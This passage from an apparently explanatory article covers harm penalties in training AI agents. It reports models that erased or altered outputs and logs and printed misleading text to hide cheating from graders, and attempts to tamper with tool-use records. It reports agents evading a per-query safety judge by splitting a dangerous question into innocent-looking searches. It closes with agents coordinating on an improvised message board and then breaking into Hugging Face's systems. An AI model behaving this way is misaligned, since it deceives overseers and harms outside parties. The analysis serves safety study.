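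A harm term gives a capable agent a new grader to fool. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to hide cheating from the automated grader by erasing or altering their outputs and logs, or by printing misleading text. It also observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Keeping those logs out of the agent's reach is the same kind of protection as hardening a test environment, and it is as necessary for a harm term as for a task reward.

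An agent can evade a weak judge without tampering with anything. The query judge in SafeSearch receives only the text of one query, so an agent could split a dangerous question into several searches that each look like general chemistry and earn the small bonus for a safe query every time. A judge that reads the whole attempt, as in MOSAIC, has a better chance of detecting the pattern, but it needs longer inputs and gives less precise credit for each step.

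### Harms that nobody listed

Every harm term also depends on someone's definition of harm. The instructions for the SafeSearch judge list categories such as violent crime, malware, defamation, privacy violations and election misinformation. A judge without access to the conversation might not recognise that a medical query reveals the user's own illness to an outside search engine. The list also doesn't cover an agent that deletes files while fixing a bug.

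Training against some harms can reduce others. MOSAIC did not train on PrivacyLens, which tests whether agents leak private information while using tools, but leakage on that test still fell modestly, from 32% to 26% for Qwen2.5 and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4. Phi-4's helpfulness score on the test also fell, from 0.87 to 0.76 out of 1, so some of its improvement may come from doing less.

The alternative is to keep adding terms to the reward as new failures are found. OpenAI plans audits to look for failures that its existing tests and graders miss, and these could become new terms. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for this kind of repeated revision holds only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents were already using an improvised message board, and an internal team noticed some of that activity at the time. Two months later,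 the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
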